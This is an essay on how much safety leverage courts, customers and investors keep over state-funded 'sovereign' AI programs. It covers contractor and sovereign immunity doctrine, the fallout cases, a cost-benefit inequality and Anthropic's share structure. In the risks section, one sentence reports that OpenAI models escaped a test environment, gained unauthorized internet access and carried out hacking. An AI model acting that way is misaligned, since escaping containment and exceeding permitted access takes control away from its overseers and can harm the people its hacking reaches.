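# Safety leverage over AI programs funded for strategic rather than commercial return

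## What state-funded strategic AI programs are and what safety leverage means

A state-funded strategic AI program is a project to build or acquire artificial intelligence that a government pays for because it wants the country to have the capability, without requiring its money back. These programs include building supercomputers and language models, and using commercial models on military networks. Many are called "sovereign AI", meaning government-backed projects to build computing capacity, models or data at home so that the country depends less on foreign providers.

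Safety leverage is the ability of someone outside a program's management to make it delay, change or stop work for safety reasons. A court has it if the judge can order a halt. A customer has some if the developer needs the sale and the customer is free to refuse to buy. Much of outsiders' leverage over AI companies depends on money, so it matters who funds a program and what the funder wants in return.

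### Strategic and commercial return

The commercial return on an AI model is what customers pay for it, plus whatever the developer's owners gain when the company's value rises. Strategic return is what a state seeks from a program apart from revenue, such as independence from foreign suppliers, military strength or prestige. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sorts countries' motives for sovereign AI into national interest (the United States and China), technological sovereignty (France) and soft power (Singapore). *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of what governments want: to keep critical systems secure, capture economic value, have models that fit local language and law, and gain influence in international rule-making.

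Economic value counts as a strategic aim when the gains go to the economy at large rather than to the funder. A ministry that pays for a national language model may hope for jobs and growth, but it doesn't receive those gains as revenue, so it has no figure that would show the project had failed. A company and its lenders will find out fairly soon if its model brings in less than it costs. A government that has paid for independence from a foreign supplier can keep believing the money was well spent for as long as it fears that supplier.

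The line between strategic and commercial funding is not sharp. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, names economic diversification, which is a way to seek income, as a key motive of the United Arab Emirates as it faces declining oil and gas revenue. Private owners can also be indifferent to revenue. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told prospective investors that he puts basic research and artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. For safety leverage, whether a program needs money that an outsider could withhold probably matters more than whether its funder is a state or a private owner.

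### The forms of state funding

The simplest form of state-funded strategic AI program is the state laboratory. Los Alamos and Sandia, two nuclear weapons laboratories in New Mexico, belong to the US Department of Energy, which hires contractors to run them. Both take part in the Genesis Mission, which *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes as an effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The mission can meet that aim without selling anything. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) puts the mission at $5 billion and counts 13 projects led by the two laboratories, in fields such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel. The first year's portfolio came to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*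 (2026).

A state can also work through a company it owns. The Emirates works mainly through G42, which has agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with Emirati capital. Joshi calls G42 a "state-owned technology group" but later calls it a private company, and the two labels are hard to reconcile. Joshi adds that its chairman is the country's national security adviser, and that post is a better guide than either label to who could make the firm stop.

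In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT subsidizes language models that private companies build. A consortium led by the telephone company SK Telecom trained one of them, A.X K1, from scratch, using ministry grants and Nvidia chips that the company bought itself. The amount of the grants is not public. According to the project's entry in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, anyone may download the model and use it commercially for free, so the ministry cannot be counting on license fees. It wants South Korea to become one of the top three AI powers. Even with the grants, SK Telecom still has its own customers and shareholders.

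The state can also buy shares. DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in mid-2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) on terms that The Decoder calls unusual. Investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang, with no voting rights and no exit for five years. Only China's state-backed AI investment fund was exempt. It invested directly and kept its voting rights, which Tencent, one of the biggest outside backers, does not have. The fund is still far from controlling the company, since Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself and led the round, as Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. State investment has since grown through a second round of nearly $16 billion, which brought in some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's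 *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* include the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom.

The US government has also begun buying shares in companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts government stakes in 40 companies, beginning with 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Much of the $8.9 billion for Intel came from grants the government had promised the company but not yet paid, so it turned a subsidy into a shareholding with little new money. It could take stakes in leading AI developers next. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a 5 percent stake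 for US sovereign funds in each of them.

Under a defense contract, the government buys from a company without taking a stake in it. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to American frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI received awards worth up to $200 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Oracle among the eight. Anthropic is not on the list, after a dispute with the department over limits on the use of its models in warfare and surveillance.

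### How many programs there are, and how capable

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps the fullest count of sovereign AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists 184 projects in 67 countries as of mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Forty-one of the projects were new in the first half of 2026. About 59 percent are infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers, 32 percent are models and 9 percent are datasets.

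The number depends on the entry rules in the methodology for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). A project needs a documented government instrument (a law, a contract, a grant agreement), a real contribution, and an explicit aim of treating domestic AI as a national asset. Speeches and press-release partnerships do not qualify. The minimum is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset, so the list includes both small language projects and the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which has a budget of $3.54 billion. Spending is concentrated in a few of the listed countries. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds, although CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

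CNAS leaves out the United States and China. It also leaves out contracts that mainly buy off-the-shelf access to commercial AI, so a good part of what defense ministries do with AI would be missing even if the two countries were included.

Most model projects that disclose a base model adapt a foreign one with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. The most common base is Meta's Llama. Of about 63 model projects, CNAS found 25 that name a base and 21 that trained a model from scratch. Most sovereign models are probably adaptations, but this is less certain because the origins of the other 17 or so are not public. More projects are training from scratch because governments worry that foreign providers might cut them off.

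CNAS judges that all of the from-scratch models trail far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Even a large one, South Korea's A.X K1, has 519 billion, less than a fifth as many as Kimi K3. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, and a small model can be the right one for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version beats one of Meta's models at that task.

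### Which risks this leaves

A model behind the frontier can still do damage. Tanner and colleagues list several ways sovereign systems can go wrong: governments may spend money on capacity that nobody uses, performance and security may fall short of what foreign suppliers offer, and a government may use the system against its own citizens. They also expect states to want domestic AI for power grids and emergency response. Even a mediocre model in charge of a grid is dangerous because of what it controls.

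Frontier risk, by contrast, covers harms that only the most capable systems can cause, or that those systems cause first. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorized internet access and carried out hacking, which CNAS describes as the first publicly known incident of its kind. Nothing in the 184 projects suggests that a sovereign model in a country such as Chile or Switzerland is close to doing that. CNAS excludes the United States and China, which hold about 75 percent and 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, by CSET's figures, and whose companies have built virtually all of the top-ranked models. If strategic funding weakens safety leverage, the effect will matter most in those two countries.

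One premise of Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* is that middle powers and emerging economies are increasingly important to the AI industry, both as buyers and as suppliers of what it needs. A country can supply capital or data centers for frontier work without having its own frontier model.

The leading American developers still depend on customers and investors, even when they have Pentagon contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic were each approaching a valuation of a trillion dollars in mid-2026, according to The Decoder. A $200 million contract is one five-thousandth of a trillion dollars, though comparing a contract with a valuation is crude. State funding of frontier AI is a matter of degree, and it could increase quickly through government shareholdings or classified work that no commercial customer sees.

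### The compliance inequality

Developers spend on safety for several reasons, and conscience is one of them. The part that outsiders can influence fits a simple comparison, the compliance inequality: a developer pays for a safety measure when it costs less than the expected losses from going without it. In symbols,

C < L + R + K

Here C is the cost of the measure, L the expected legal penalties from skipping it, R the expected loss of customers' business, and K the expected extra cost of raising capital. Each term on the right is the developer's expected loss without the measure minus its expected loss with it.

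Suppose a safety test costs a developer $20 million, and skipping it carries expected losses of $10 million in legal penalties, $9 million in lost customers and $6 million in higher financing costs. The $10 million could reflect a 5 percent chance of a $200 million judgment, and the $6 million could reflect lenders and shareholders asking for an extra 0.3 percentage points of return on $2 billion. The expected losses total $25 million, which is more than the test costs, so the developer runs the test.

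It does so with only $5 million to spare, and every term on the right is larger than that, so the developer would skip the test if any one of them were removed. The numbers are made up, and with different ones the developer could still run the test after losing a term or two. It helps to change the terms one at a time because a state funder may remove one pressure and leave the others unchanged, and whether the test still happens depends on those that remain.

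Commercial pressure itself sets a low standard for safety. Suppose that skipping the test exposes the public to $300 million of expected harm, and only $25 million of that falls on the developer. If the test cost $30 million, a developer that followed the inequality would not run it, even though it would be worth ten times its price to everyone else. Private funding serves as the baseline here because it is the usual case, not as a standard of good conduct.

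Strategic funding can also raise the cost of testing on the left-hand side. If the test takes four weeks and the ministry values each week of lead over a rival at $3 million, the delay adds $12 million. The total cost is then $32 million, and the same $25 million of expected losses no longer justifies the test. But a state that wants a working weapon or a reliable grid loses something when the system fails, and that loss belongs on the right-hand side with the penalties. A government also answers to the people who would bear the harm, which a company does not. It is much less clear how strongly these incentives affect the office that runs the program, which has a schedule to keep and does not pay for accidents from its own budget. Researchers have compared how well public and private bodies obey the same rules.

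A substitute control is a constraint, existing or potential, that can hold a program back where commercial pressures are weak. An official's power to refuse an operating permit would be one, if the refusal holds.

### A test for historical cases

Earlier state programs in nuclear weapons, aviation and spaceflight had many bodies with "safety" in their names, but the existence of such a body doesn't show that it mattered. A lever counts as having constrained a program only if there is a record linking it to a dated delay, redesign, closure or expense.

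In a hypothetical case, an inspector criticizes a laboratory's planned training run in March, and in April the laboratory postpones the run by six weeks. The inspection counts as leverage if the minutes of the April meeting cite the inspector, but not if they attribute the delay to a late shipment of chips, however stern the inspector's report was. Likewise, a new committee or a published set of principles counts only once it changes a date or leads somebody to spend money. The agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks allow "lawful operational use", and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, told DefenseScoop that this wording acknowledged some of the anxieties about frontier AI. It may have, but by this test the phrase will not be a constraint until somebody can point to a deployment that it delayed or changed.

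The test has a fairly large blind spot, because people often respond to a lever before anyone uses it. When the developer in the $20 million example runs its test, nobody sues and no customer leaves, so the only trace is a budget line that may not mention lawsuits. If managers drop a plan because they know a regulator would block it, there may be no trace at all. The test will therefore miss some real constraints, and it will favor those that were visibly enforced over those that worked by deterrence. That limitation seems acceptable, since the alternative is to trust a program's own account of its caution.

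The choice of cases creates a related problem, because well-documented programs are not a random sample of state programs. Accidents lead to inquiries that publish reports, and lawsuits force agencies to hand over files. Some countries open their archives and others don't, and historians may never study secret programs that went smoothly. The resulting bias is hard to correct for. Lawsuits, for instance, will tend to look effective partly because litigation produces the documents the test relies on. A good case can show that a control was able to change a state program, and by what steps, but not how likely such a control is to work. If six reactors closed under court order, that would prove that courts can close reactors, but not show how many others kept running despite similar suits that nobody wrote up.

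## Lawsuits and liability

In the compliance inequality, L is what a developer expects to lose in court if it skips a safety measure. The developer incurs this loss only if someone is hurt, finds a defendant a court will let them sue, proves the case, and collects money the developer would otherwise have kept. State involvement can stop a claim at any step after the injury.

Suppose an AI system that controls the switches on a power grid sends current through a fallen cable and burns a passing driver. The developer had skipped a test that would have caught the fault. The driver's legal position depends heavily on whether the developer was a private laboratory, a government contractor, a government agency or a company owned by a foreign state.

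### A private laboratory

If a private company sold the system to an ordinary American utility, the driver can sue the company under state tort law. She can argue negligence, which means showing that the company owed her reasonable care, fell short of it by skipping the test, and so caused her burns. She can also argue that the system was a defective product. Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user.

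Before trial, a plaintiff's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, including any email in which a manager decided a safety test would take too long. A jury can add punitive damages if it finds the company's conduct reckless. The prospect of jurors reading such an email probably gives companies a strong reason to settle.

Even so, a private developer is not easy to sue. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability law assumes technologies are stable and harms can be traced to their causes, while AI models are opaque and many firms contribute to each one. Claimants therefore start with less evidence than the companies they sue.

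### A government contractor

Now suppose the company built the same system for the Army, to run the grid on a base. The driver can still sue, but the company may have a defense that comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off Virginia in 1983 but could not get out, and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000. The Court held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment when three conditions are met:

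1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions limit the defense to features that a government officer actually considered. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the government should decide how to trade safety against combat effectiveness, and that contractors facing such suits would raise their prices, so the government would end up paying. Even where the defense fails, a contractor that can add its expected judgments to the contract price has very little L of its own.

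The third condition is meant to stop a contractor from protecting itself by keeping quiet about risks, but it covers only the dangers that the contractor knows about. Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the defense would apply however blatant the defect, "so long as the contractor missed it." A developer that never ran the test has no bad result to report, so in the driver's case the defense could shield the developer from liability for the omission that injured her.

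The protection *Boyle* gives AI companies depends on what the government ordered. The opinion gives two examples of purchases for which a manufacturer could still be sued: helicopters ordered from stock by model number, and an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. If the Pentagon buys a general-purpose model the way any company would, the purchase looks much like the stock helicopter order. But if the Army's written requirements said that the system must switch lines without waiting for a human operator to confirm, a suit over the missing confirmation would probably fail.

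Lower courts later extended the defense, applying similar reasoning to claims over burn pits and to contractors who worked alongside troops in combat, according to the law firm Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*. The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the defense in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* A Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built a bomb with tools he checked out at work, and his attack killed five people. The Army found that Fluor had failed to escort and supervise him as its contract required. A 6–3 majority let a wounded soldier's negligence suit continue because the government had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did.

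*Hencely* gives contractors a reason to follow the government's safety instructions, because they lose protection when they depart from them. It doesn't help a victim injured by the instructions themselves. Contractors will also pass some of the new cost back to the state. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were poised to reconsider their pricing.

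The government may still indemnify a contractor that the courts won't protect. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defense agencies indemnify contractors against risks that a contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The indemnity covers losses beyond the contractor's insurance and has no fixed ceiling, but it excludes willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's principal officials. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents. The Department of Energy indemnifies its nuclear contractors under the Act, up to a limit that Congress set at $10 billion in 2005 and tied to inflation. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065. Price-Anderson would cover the company that runs Los Alamos if an AI system caused a nuclear accident there, but not if the system caused a non-nuclear injury, such as a driver's burns from a power line.

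Indemnities help victims by giving them a defendant that can pay, but they weaken deterrence because the judgment no longer costs the contractor much.

### A government agency

If the Department of Energy built and ran the system itself, the driver has to sue the United States, because federal employees are personally immune for what they do on the job. Until 1946 the government was immune too, unless Congress passed a private bill for the victim. That year, the Federal Tort Claims Act waived sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent, for many wrongs by federal employees.

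*The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) lays out the procedure. The driver must first present a written claim to the agency within two years, naming a sum that she generally can't exceed later. She may go to court once the agency denies the claim, or once six months pass without a decision. She can't win punitive damages. She must also prove a negligent or wrongful act, so she can't rely on a theory of liability without fault.

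The main obstacle is the discretionary function exception, which preserves the government's immunity from claims based on an official's exercise of discretion, even if the official abused that discretion. The Supreme Court read the exception broadly in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), a case about a government program with a strategic purpose. After the Second World War, the United States had to feed occupied Germany, Japan and Korea, partly for fear of unrest, so the Army reopened ordnance plants to make fertilizer from ammonium nitrate, a component of explosives. In April 1947, a cargo of the fertilizer caught fire on a ship at Texas City, Texas. The explosions leveled much of the city and killed nearly 600 people.

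In January of that year, a railroad safety bureau had written to the Army about a boxcar fire and suggested bagging the fertilizer at a lower temperature. Commanders at two of the plants advised against it because cooling would raise costs or reduce output. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that courts could not call this kind of decision negligence. It found that the alleged failures, including the bag labels and the wax coating, occurred at a "planning rather than operational level" and threw out the claims. The Fifth Circuit's *In Re Texas City Disaster Litigation* (1952) lists about 273 suits by some 8,485 plaintiffs. Their only remaining recourse was Congress, where a Senate subcommittee held hearings on a settlement bill in 1955, as HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City* (2025) notes. Payments eventually totaled roughly $17 million, against claims of $200 million.

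The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz, a two-month-old, caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that federal officials had licensed it without receiving the safety data that the law required. The Court unanimously held that a judge must first ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether it was the sort of choice that involves public policy. An official who breaks a specific mandatory rule had no choice, so the exception does not apply.

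Whether the injured driver can sue depends largely on the wording of the department's own rules. If they say that every grid-control system must pass the test before connection, the government can be sued for skipping it. If they say that managers should consider testing, it probably can't. Contino and Kuersten note that a few mandatory phrases in otherwise permissive guidance may not be enough to remove an agency's discretion, and that a state's safety law cannot remove it, because only a federal directive can. An agency that fears lawsuits therefore has some reason to keep its safety rules vague.

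Even if the plaintiff wins, any award of more than $2,500 normally comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury appropriation that the agency does not have to repay. Contino and Kuersten put payments under the Act at about $525 million across the whole government in fiscal 2022. These payments are substantial for victims, but they do not come out of the budget of the office that skipped the test.

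### Secret evidence

The driver also needs proof, and on a classified project the government can withhold it. The state secrets privilege lets the head of a department refuse to produce evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, three months before *Dalehite*. An Air Force bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, and the Court upheld the refusal. The widows settled for $170,000. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment.

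When the government invokes the state secrets privilege, a lawsuit can continue without the privileged evidence if other proof exists, but courts sometimes dismiss the case. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, over its alleged role in secret CIA prisoner flights. Only the government can invoke the privilege, but in this case it also shielded a private company. A suit over an AI system on a classified network could be dismissed for the same reason, because the logs needed to explain why the model acted may be secret.

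*Hencely* has made this conflict more likely, because more suits against military contractors will now reach the stage at which lawyers demand documents. According to the law firm Freshfields, the three dissenters warned of discovery of classified material and cross-examination of commanders about wartime policy.

### A foreign state-owned developer

If the utility bought the system from a company owned by a foreign government, the driver's claim falls under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. A court would first look at who owns the company. The Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that a company shares in a state's immunity as its instrumentality only if the state itself directly owns a majority of the shares. Ownership through a parent company or control by other means isn't enough. On that basis, DeepSeek, in which China's state-backed AI fund holds a minority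 stake, would be an ordinary private defendant. For G42, share ownership would matter more than its chairman's position as the Emirati national security adviser.

A company that qualifies for immunity can still lose it under the commercial activity exception. The exception covers suits based on a state's commercial activity in the United States, on an act there connected with commercial activity elsewhere, or on an act abroad that is connected with such activity and has a direct effect in the United States. Under the statute, courts must judge whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose.

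The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992). Argentina had issued bonds as part of a plan to stabilize its currency, then put off paying them, and argued that it had acted for public ends. A unanimous Court held that the purpose was irrelevant and that issuing bonds is commercial because private parties do it too. It said the same of a contract to buy army boots or even bullets. A strategic motive alone therefore gives no immunity. Selling grid software to an American utility is a commercial act even if the seller's government cares only about prestige or influence.

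The outcome changes if the foreign government uses its AI instead of selling it. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American citizen alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer in Maryland with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the noncommercial tort exception he relied on requires the whole wrong to occur in the United States, and the operators had acted from abroad. The same reasoning would probably block a suit over an AI agent that a foreign intelligence service sent into an American power grid.

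Even if the driver wins, she may have trouble collecting. If the company does business in the United States, she can generally go after its property there. If everything it owns is in its home country, she must ask the courts there to enforce an American judgment against one of their own national champions.

### European product liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will strengthen the claims of people injured by defective AI products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes liability without fault. The victim must still show a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or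 the manufacturer's authorized representative, and so may avoid a dispute over a foreign state's immunity.

The exemption that matters most for state-funded AI covers free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Apertus, which Swiss public universities released under an open license, seems to qualify. A company that builds such a model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects, but the original developer is not. State funding could therefore produce a widely used model whose developer is not liable to the people it harms. A free model from a company such as SK Telecom is harder to classify, because giving software away can be part of a business.

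Public money does not by itself make an activity noncommercial. In *Veedfald* (2001), decided under the older directive, a publicly funded Danish hospital that had ruined a donor kidney with a defective fluid argued that it had no economic purpose. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument. The new directive is worded differently, but a ministry that supplies AI to hospitals or utilities for free could still be covered by it. Systems that an army builds for its own use are less likely to be covered, because they may never reach a market.

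In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims over AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims who cannot use the product rules, including businesses and people whose loss is purely financial, must rely on national law.

### The fallout cases

The longest test of these rules came from nuclear weapons. The United States set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and the wind carried fallout into Utah, Arizona and other states. Ranchers who had lost thousands of sheep in 1953 sued the government, but a judge ruled against them in 1956. In 1982 the same judge found that government lawyers and officials had deceived him at the first trial, and he ordered a new one, but an appeals court reversed him.

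*Allen v. United States* followed in 1979, with nearly 1,200 plaintiffs who had cancer or had lost relatives to it. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as test cases. In May 1984 he ruled for the plaintiffs in ten and awarded about $2.7 million, finding that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, had negligently failed to warn people downwind and to measure their exposure properly. He accepted that the decision to test was discretionary but held that the carelessness in carrying it out was not. The Tenth Circuit reversed in 1987, holding that decisions about how to monitor fallout and what to tell the public were also policy judgments. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1988.

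Plaintiffs could not avoid the government's immunity by suing the private companies that helped run the atomic tests. A 1984 law turns claims against those contractors into claims against the United States, with all of its immunities. The U.S. Supreme Court cited that law in *Hencely* as an example of Congress expressly protecting contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) lists similar legislation among Congress's options if it wants to undo the ruling. Congress could also pass such a law for AI contractors.

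The victims' money came from the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of October 1990, which offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers, $75,000 to participants at the test sites, and $100,000 to uranium miners. Claimants had to show where they had been and what illness they had, but not negligence. The program had paid about $2.6 billion on more than 40,000 claims when it lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it on July 4, 2025, raised the payment for downwinders and test participants to $100,000, and extended it to more places, including communities near Manhattan Project waste in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claims are due by the end of 2027.

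The lawsuits did not constrain the weapons program, if the measure is a dated delay or redesign. The ranchers lost in 1956, and the commission carried out 29 tests in Nevada the following year. *Allen* began 17 years after the last above-ground explosion. The suits forced the release of records and may have helped persuade Congress to pay, but by then the officials who had chosen when to test and whom to warn had long since left their posts.

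### The legal term reworked

The legal term can now be broken into the steps of a claim:

L = h × s × J × b

Here h is the chance that skipping the measure injures someone, s is the chance that the victim gets past every legal obstacle and wins, J is the size of the judgment, and b is the share of it that the developer pays. The 5 percent chance of a $200 million judgment in the earlier example could come from a 10 percent chance of injury and a 50 percent chance that the victim wins. If the developer pays the whole judgment, its expected cost is the same $10 million.

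The test costs $20 million, and the expected losses from customers and investors are $15 million, so the developer runs the test only if L exceeds $5 million. With h and J fixed, s × b must exceed one quarter. The values below are invented, and the other two terms are held constant.

| Defendant | s | b | L | Test runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory | 50% | 100% | $10 million | Yes |
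| Contractor, defect in the approved design | 5% | 100% | $1 million | No |
| Contractor, departed from instructions | 50% | 100% | $10 million | Yes |
| The same contractor with an indemnity | 50% | 10% | $1 million | No |
| Federal agency | 10% | 0% | $0 | No |
| Foreign state-owned seller | 40% | 50% | $4 million | No |

The foreign seller is close to the threshold and would cross it if it had a few assets within reach of American courts. For the agency, b is zero, so L stays at zero however easy it becomes to sue. Repealing the discretionary function exception would compensate more victims but wouldn't change what the program office pays unless Congress also charged judgments to the agency. Congress did this for discrimination and whistleblower cases in a 2002 law that requires agencies to reimburse the Judgment Fund.

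Lawsuits can also embarrass officials and take up their time in answering lawyers, and either may matter more to a civil servant than money does. But both effects depend on a case lasting long enough to produce documents, and immunity often ends it before then.

### Whether liability restrains private laboratories

State funding may remove little safety leverage here, because the threat of liability was never large for the worst harms. No defendant can lose more than it owns, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. The measure is worth $500 million to society, but it would save a developer worth $1 trillion at most $100 million in expected damages, and a startup worth $1 billion at most $100,000. Even $100 million is too high, because a company that had just caused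 a catastrophe would lose most of its value before any court could order it to pay.

For catastrophes, then, the objection is largely right, but it is much weaker for the harms that courts usually handle. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over pirated books and to destroy its copies of the files. That suit was not about safety, but it shows that a claim can cost a leading developer a large sum and change what it does. The evidence from safety cases is thinner. Character Technologies announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chats, after several families had sued, but its statement cited press reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits were at most part of the reason.

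A private developer's assets limit the damages it can pay, but the United States can pay almost any judgment, as Contino and Kuersten point out. A government program is therefore the only developer that could in principle bear the full cost of a disaster. Immunity law and the Judgment Fund prevent it from doing so, but Congress can change both.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts address the limit of a developer's assets by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. That might work against a private laboratory, but it can't work against a federal agency because the Federal Tort Claims Act rules out punitive damages.

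## Investors and lenders

The last term in the compliance inequality, K, is the extra cost of capital for a developer that skips a safety measure. It could be large, because frontier developers raise so much money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total fundraising at $141 billion. If investors had demanded an extra 0.3 percentage points of return on that sum because of a skipped test, that would cost about $423 million a year, more than twenty times as much as the $20 million test in the earlier example.

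### How capital can enforce safety

The mildest thing an investor can do is charge more. An investor can also refuse to fund a developer, which stops the work if nobody else steps in. Lenders have more reason than shareholders to be careful, because shareholders profit if a gamble pays off while lenders get back only the loan and the interest. A lender can write conditions into the loan, such as an outside audit before each release, and demand early repayment if the developer breaks them.

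Shareholders can vote for directors, who can order a delay or replace the chief executive. An American company that sells shares to the public must also describe its material risks, and buyers can sue if the description misleads them. But this duty covers only risks to investors, so a company need not mention harm to other people that wouldn't affect its share price. Nor do the rules require a company to reduce the risks it discloses. Disclosure also protects the company, because buyers who were warned can't easily claim they were deceived. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," though Mowshowitz thinks the company still plays down the danger.

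The largest funds have a further reason to care. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that pension funds and big asset managers own pieces of nearly every large company, so they cannot diversify away from a failure that spreads through the economy. They therefore bear some of the public harm that a developer's own accounts leave out. Rosenbacke and colleagues want these funds to ask each laboratory who can stop a training run, publish which laboratories answered, and vote or withhold money accordingly. They expect this to work mainly because trustees fear being held responsible later for a risk that others had named in public.

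### What investors reward

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that in practice capital "more often prices the speed." They infer this from the size of the industry's commitments and don't measure how share prices respond to safety records. Anthropic's listing fits their argument fairly well. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the stock. If they did, K would have the wrong sign, because a promise to be careful would raise a developer's cost of capital.

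The company has also made commitments that it can pay for only with revenue or new capital. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the filing, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. He reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow the pace of development on its own, so people who buy the shares on those terms are investing in fast development.

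Investors have at least once opposed a board that tried to restrain a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. It is unclear whether the dispute was about safety. There seems to be no public record of an investor making a frontier developer delay a model on safety grounds.

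### Anthropic's share structure

Investors who wanted to intervene at Anthropic would have trouble doing it by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company they own. That share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, however many other shares exist. Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N, which generally has no vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that buyers of Class A "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter."

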